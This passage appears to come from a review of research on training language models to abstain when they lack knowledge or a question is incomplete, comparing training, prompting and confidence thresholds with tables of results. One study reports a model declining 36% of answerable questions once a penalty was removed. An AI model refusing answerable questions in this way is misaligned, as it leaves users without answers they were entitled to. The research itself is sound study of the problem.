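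They compared the method with two others. One trains the model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong, much as the Llama 3 developers did. The other, self-consistency, needs no training. The model answers once, then gives k additional, varied answers, and abstains if fewer than half of them match the first. The table shows correct answers, wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions per 100 TriviaQA questions. An abstention counts as unnecessary if the original model answered that question correctly.

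| Model | Original | Self-consistency | Trained to say "I don't know" | Trained on self-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56 / 41 / – | 15 / 2 / 41 | 34 / 6 / 22 | 50 / 14 / 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 / 15 / – | 58 / 2 / 22 | 70 / 10 / 9 | 75 / 10 / 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77 / 22 / – | 74 / 11 / 4 | 64 / 7 / 13 | 74 / 10 / 5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77 / 23 / – | 73 / 14 / 4 | 62 / 6 / 15 | 72 / 9 / 6 |

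Training on self-checks reduced wrong answers by 32% to 70% across the eight models, but it also reduced correct answers by 1 to 6 per 100 questions. Recall, the share of known questions that a model still answers, was 86% for Qwen 2.5 3B after this training, compared with 60% after "I don't know" training and 27% with self-consistency.

The figure for self-consistency is low because the small Qwen and Llama models had to judge whether their own answers matched, and often failed. A program can compare true-or-false verdicts without a model, so this failure should not affect them, although verdicts can match by chance.

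Where self-consistency worked, training added little accuracy. With Gemma 2 9B, the two methods happened to have almost the same coverage, 85% and 84%, and their selective accuracies were 87% and 88%. On HotpotQA, which the researchers did not use for training, both had a selective accuracy of 56%, with recall of 79% for self-consistency and 81% for training. For such a model, the main benefit of training is that it replaces many calls with one, although the reply is longer because the model writes out the check.

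Each training run took about 12 hours on four data-center graphics cards, not counting the work of generating the traces. Users also cannot rely on traces from another model, since Gemma 2 9B hardly ever abstained after training on traces from Qwen 2.5 7B.

Altinisik and colleagues compared training with a prompt that put an unrelated question and answer before the real question to disrupt the model, rather than with a plain instruction to abstain. With Gemma 2 2B, the prompt gave a selective accuracy of 94% and a recall of 56%, compared with 76% and 90% after training. Because the prompt made the model abstain far more often, these figures do not show which method better distinguishes known from unknown answers.

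### Training models to notice missing information

A model may also need to abstain because the question is incomplete, even if it has learned all the relevant facts. An incomplete question resembles a claim with insufficient evidence. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to handle such questions. They trained it first on 4,600 worked examples, some about fact-checking, and then on its own attempts at mathematics problems, about 30% of which lacked necessary information.

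In the practice stage, a correct answer to a complete problem earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and "I don't know" lost 1 point. For an incomplete problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and correctly naming what was missing earned another 0.7. Replies in the right format earned a further point. When a problem appears complete but the model cannot solve it, guessing is therefore a better choice than "I don't know". These rewards teach the model to recognize incomplete problems, but not to admit when it cannot solve a complete one.

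| Version of Qwen 2.5 3B | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 19% | 9% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 50% | 23% | 59% |
| Worked examples only | 55% | 17% | 52% |
| Full training | 57% | 20% | 68% |

The original model declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the improvement in abstention. Full training was better than the prompt on all three measures, so it did more than make the model cautious. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined 82% of the unanswerable questions but also 36% of the answerable ones.

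The gains were smaller on tests the researchers had not used for training. On one of them, Abstain-QA, correct abstentions rose from 30% to 40% and false abstentions from 15% to 17%.

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained a model on one question, which asks for the cost of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. The model wrote 32 answers to it in each of ten rounds. A frozen copy of the model processed the same answers with an extra instruction to answer if the information allowed it and otherwise abstain. Training then moved the model's word probabilities towards those of the copy, so that the model would behave as if it had the instruction. The test had 744 questions on mathematics, history and science.

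| Model | Method | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Original | 84.7% | 0.3% | 53.5% |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 82.6% | 0.6% | 69.6% |
| | One training example | 83.8% | 0.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| | One training example | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |
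| Qwen3 8B | Original | 92.1% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 90.0% | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| | One training example | 89.1% | 2.6% | 85.9% |

For the 4B model, training produced about 46 more correct abstentions and 11 fewer correct answers than the instruction did. For the 1.7B model, the instruction worked better. Li and Gu blame excessive caution late in training, but that is hard to reconcile with a false abstention rate of 0.3%.

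The benefit of training depends heavily on the example used. Training on the payphone question gave the 4B model an overall score of 86.6%, compared with 81.9% for the instruction. Li and Gu also propose a way to rank possible examples before training. Training on the two top-ranked examples gave scores of 83.9% and 82.5%, only slightly better than the instruction, and training on the two bottom-ranked examples brought almost no improvement over the original model. Someone who can add a sentence to the prompt therefore has little reason to start with training.

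### Prompting and training at equal coverage

A trained model may make fewer errors just because it answers fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They compared TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, with a model that did not have this training and withheld its least confident answers. They set the confidence threshold so that both models answered the same number of questions. The tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

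At equal coverage, one method can have a lower error rate than another by answering more accurately or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and must withhold 30 answers. If 25 of the withheld answers are wrong, 15 errors remain among the other 70, a rate of 21%. If training also corrects four more of those 70 answers than it spoils, 11 errors remain, a rate of 16%.

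TruthRL chose which answers to withhold about as well as semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. On average, 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld had originally been wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy and 59.5% for a threshold on the model's own token probabilities. TruthRL's lower error rate came from better answers, with a net gain of about five correct answers per 100 questions answered.

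Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly and left abstention to a separate confidence score based on the models' internal states. At equal coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. The user can also change the score's threshold for abstaining at any time, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely moved even after retraining with different rewards. Like Nguyen and colleagues' policy, the method works only with a local model, and it needs some labelled examples.

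This comparison covers confidence scores, not instructions to abstain. Liang and colleagues and Li and Gu tested prompts, but did not equalize coverage across methods. None of these training studies reports a comparison at equal coverage on true-or-false verdicts. A user who has a trained model and can read the original model's label probabilities could make one. They would keep the original model's most confident verdicts, as many as the trained model gives, and count the errors in both sets.
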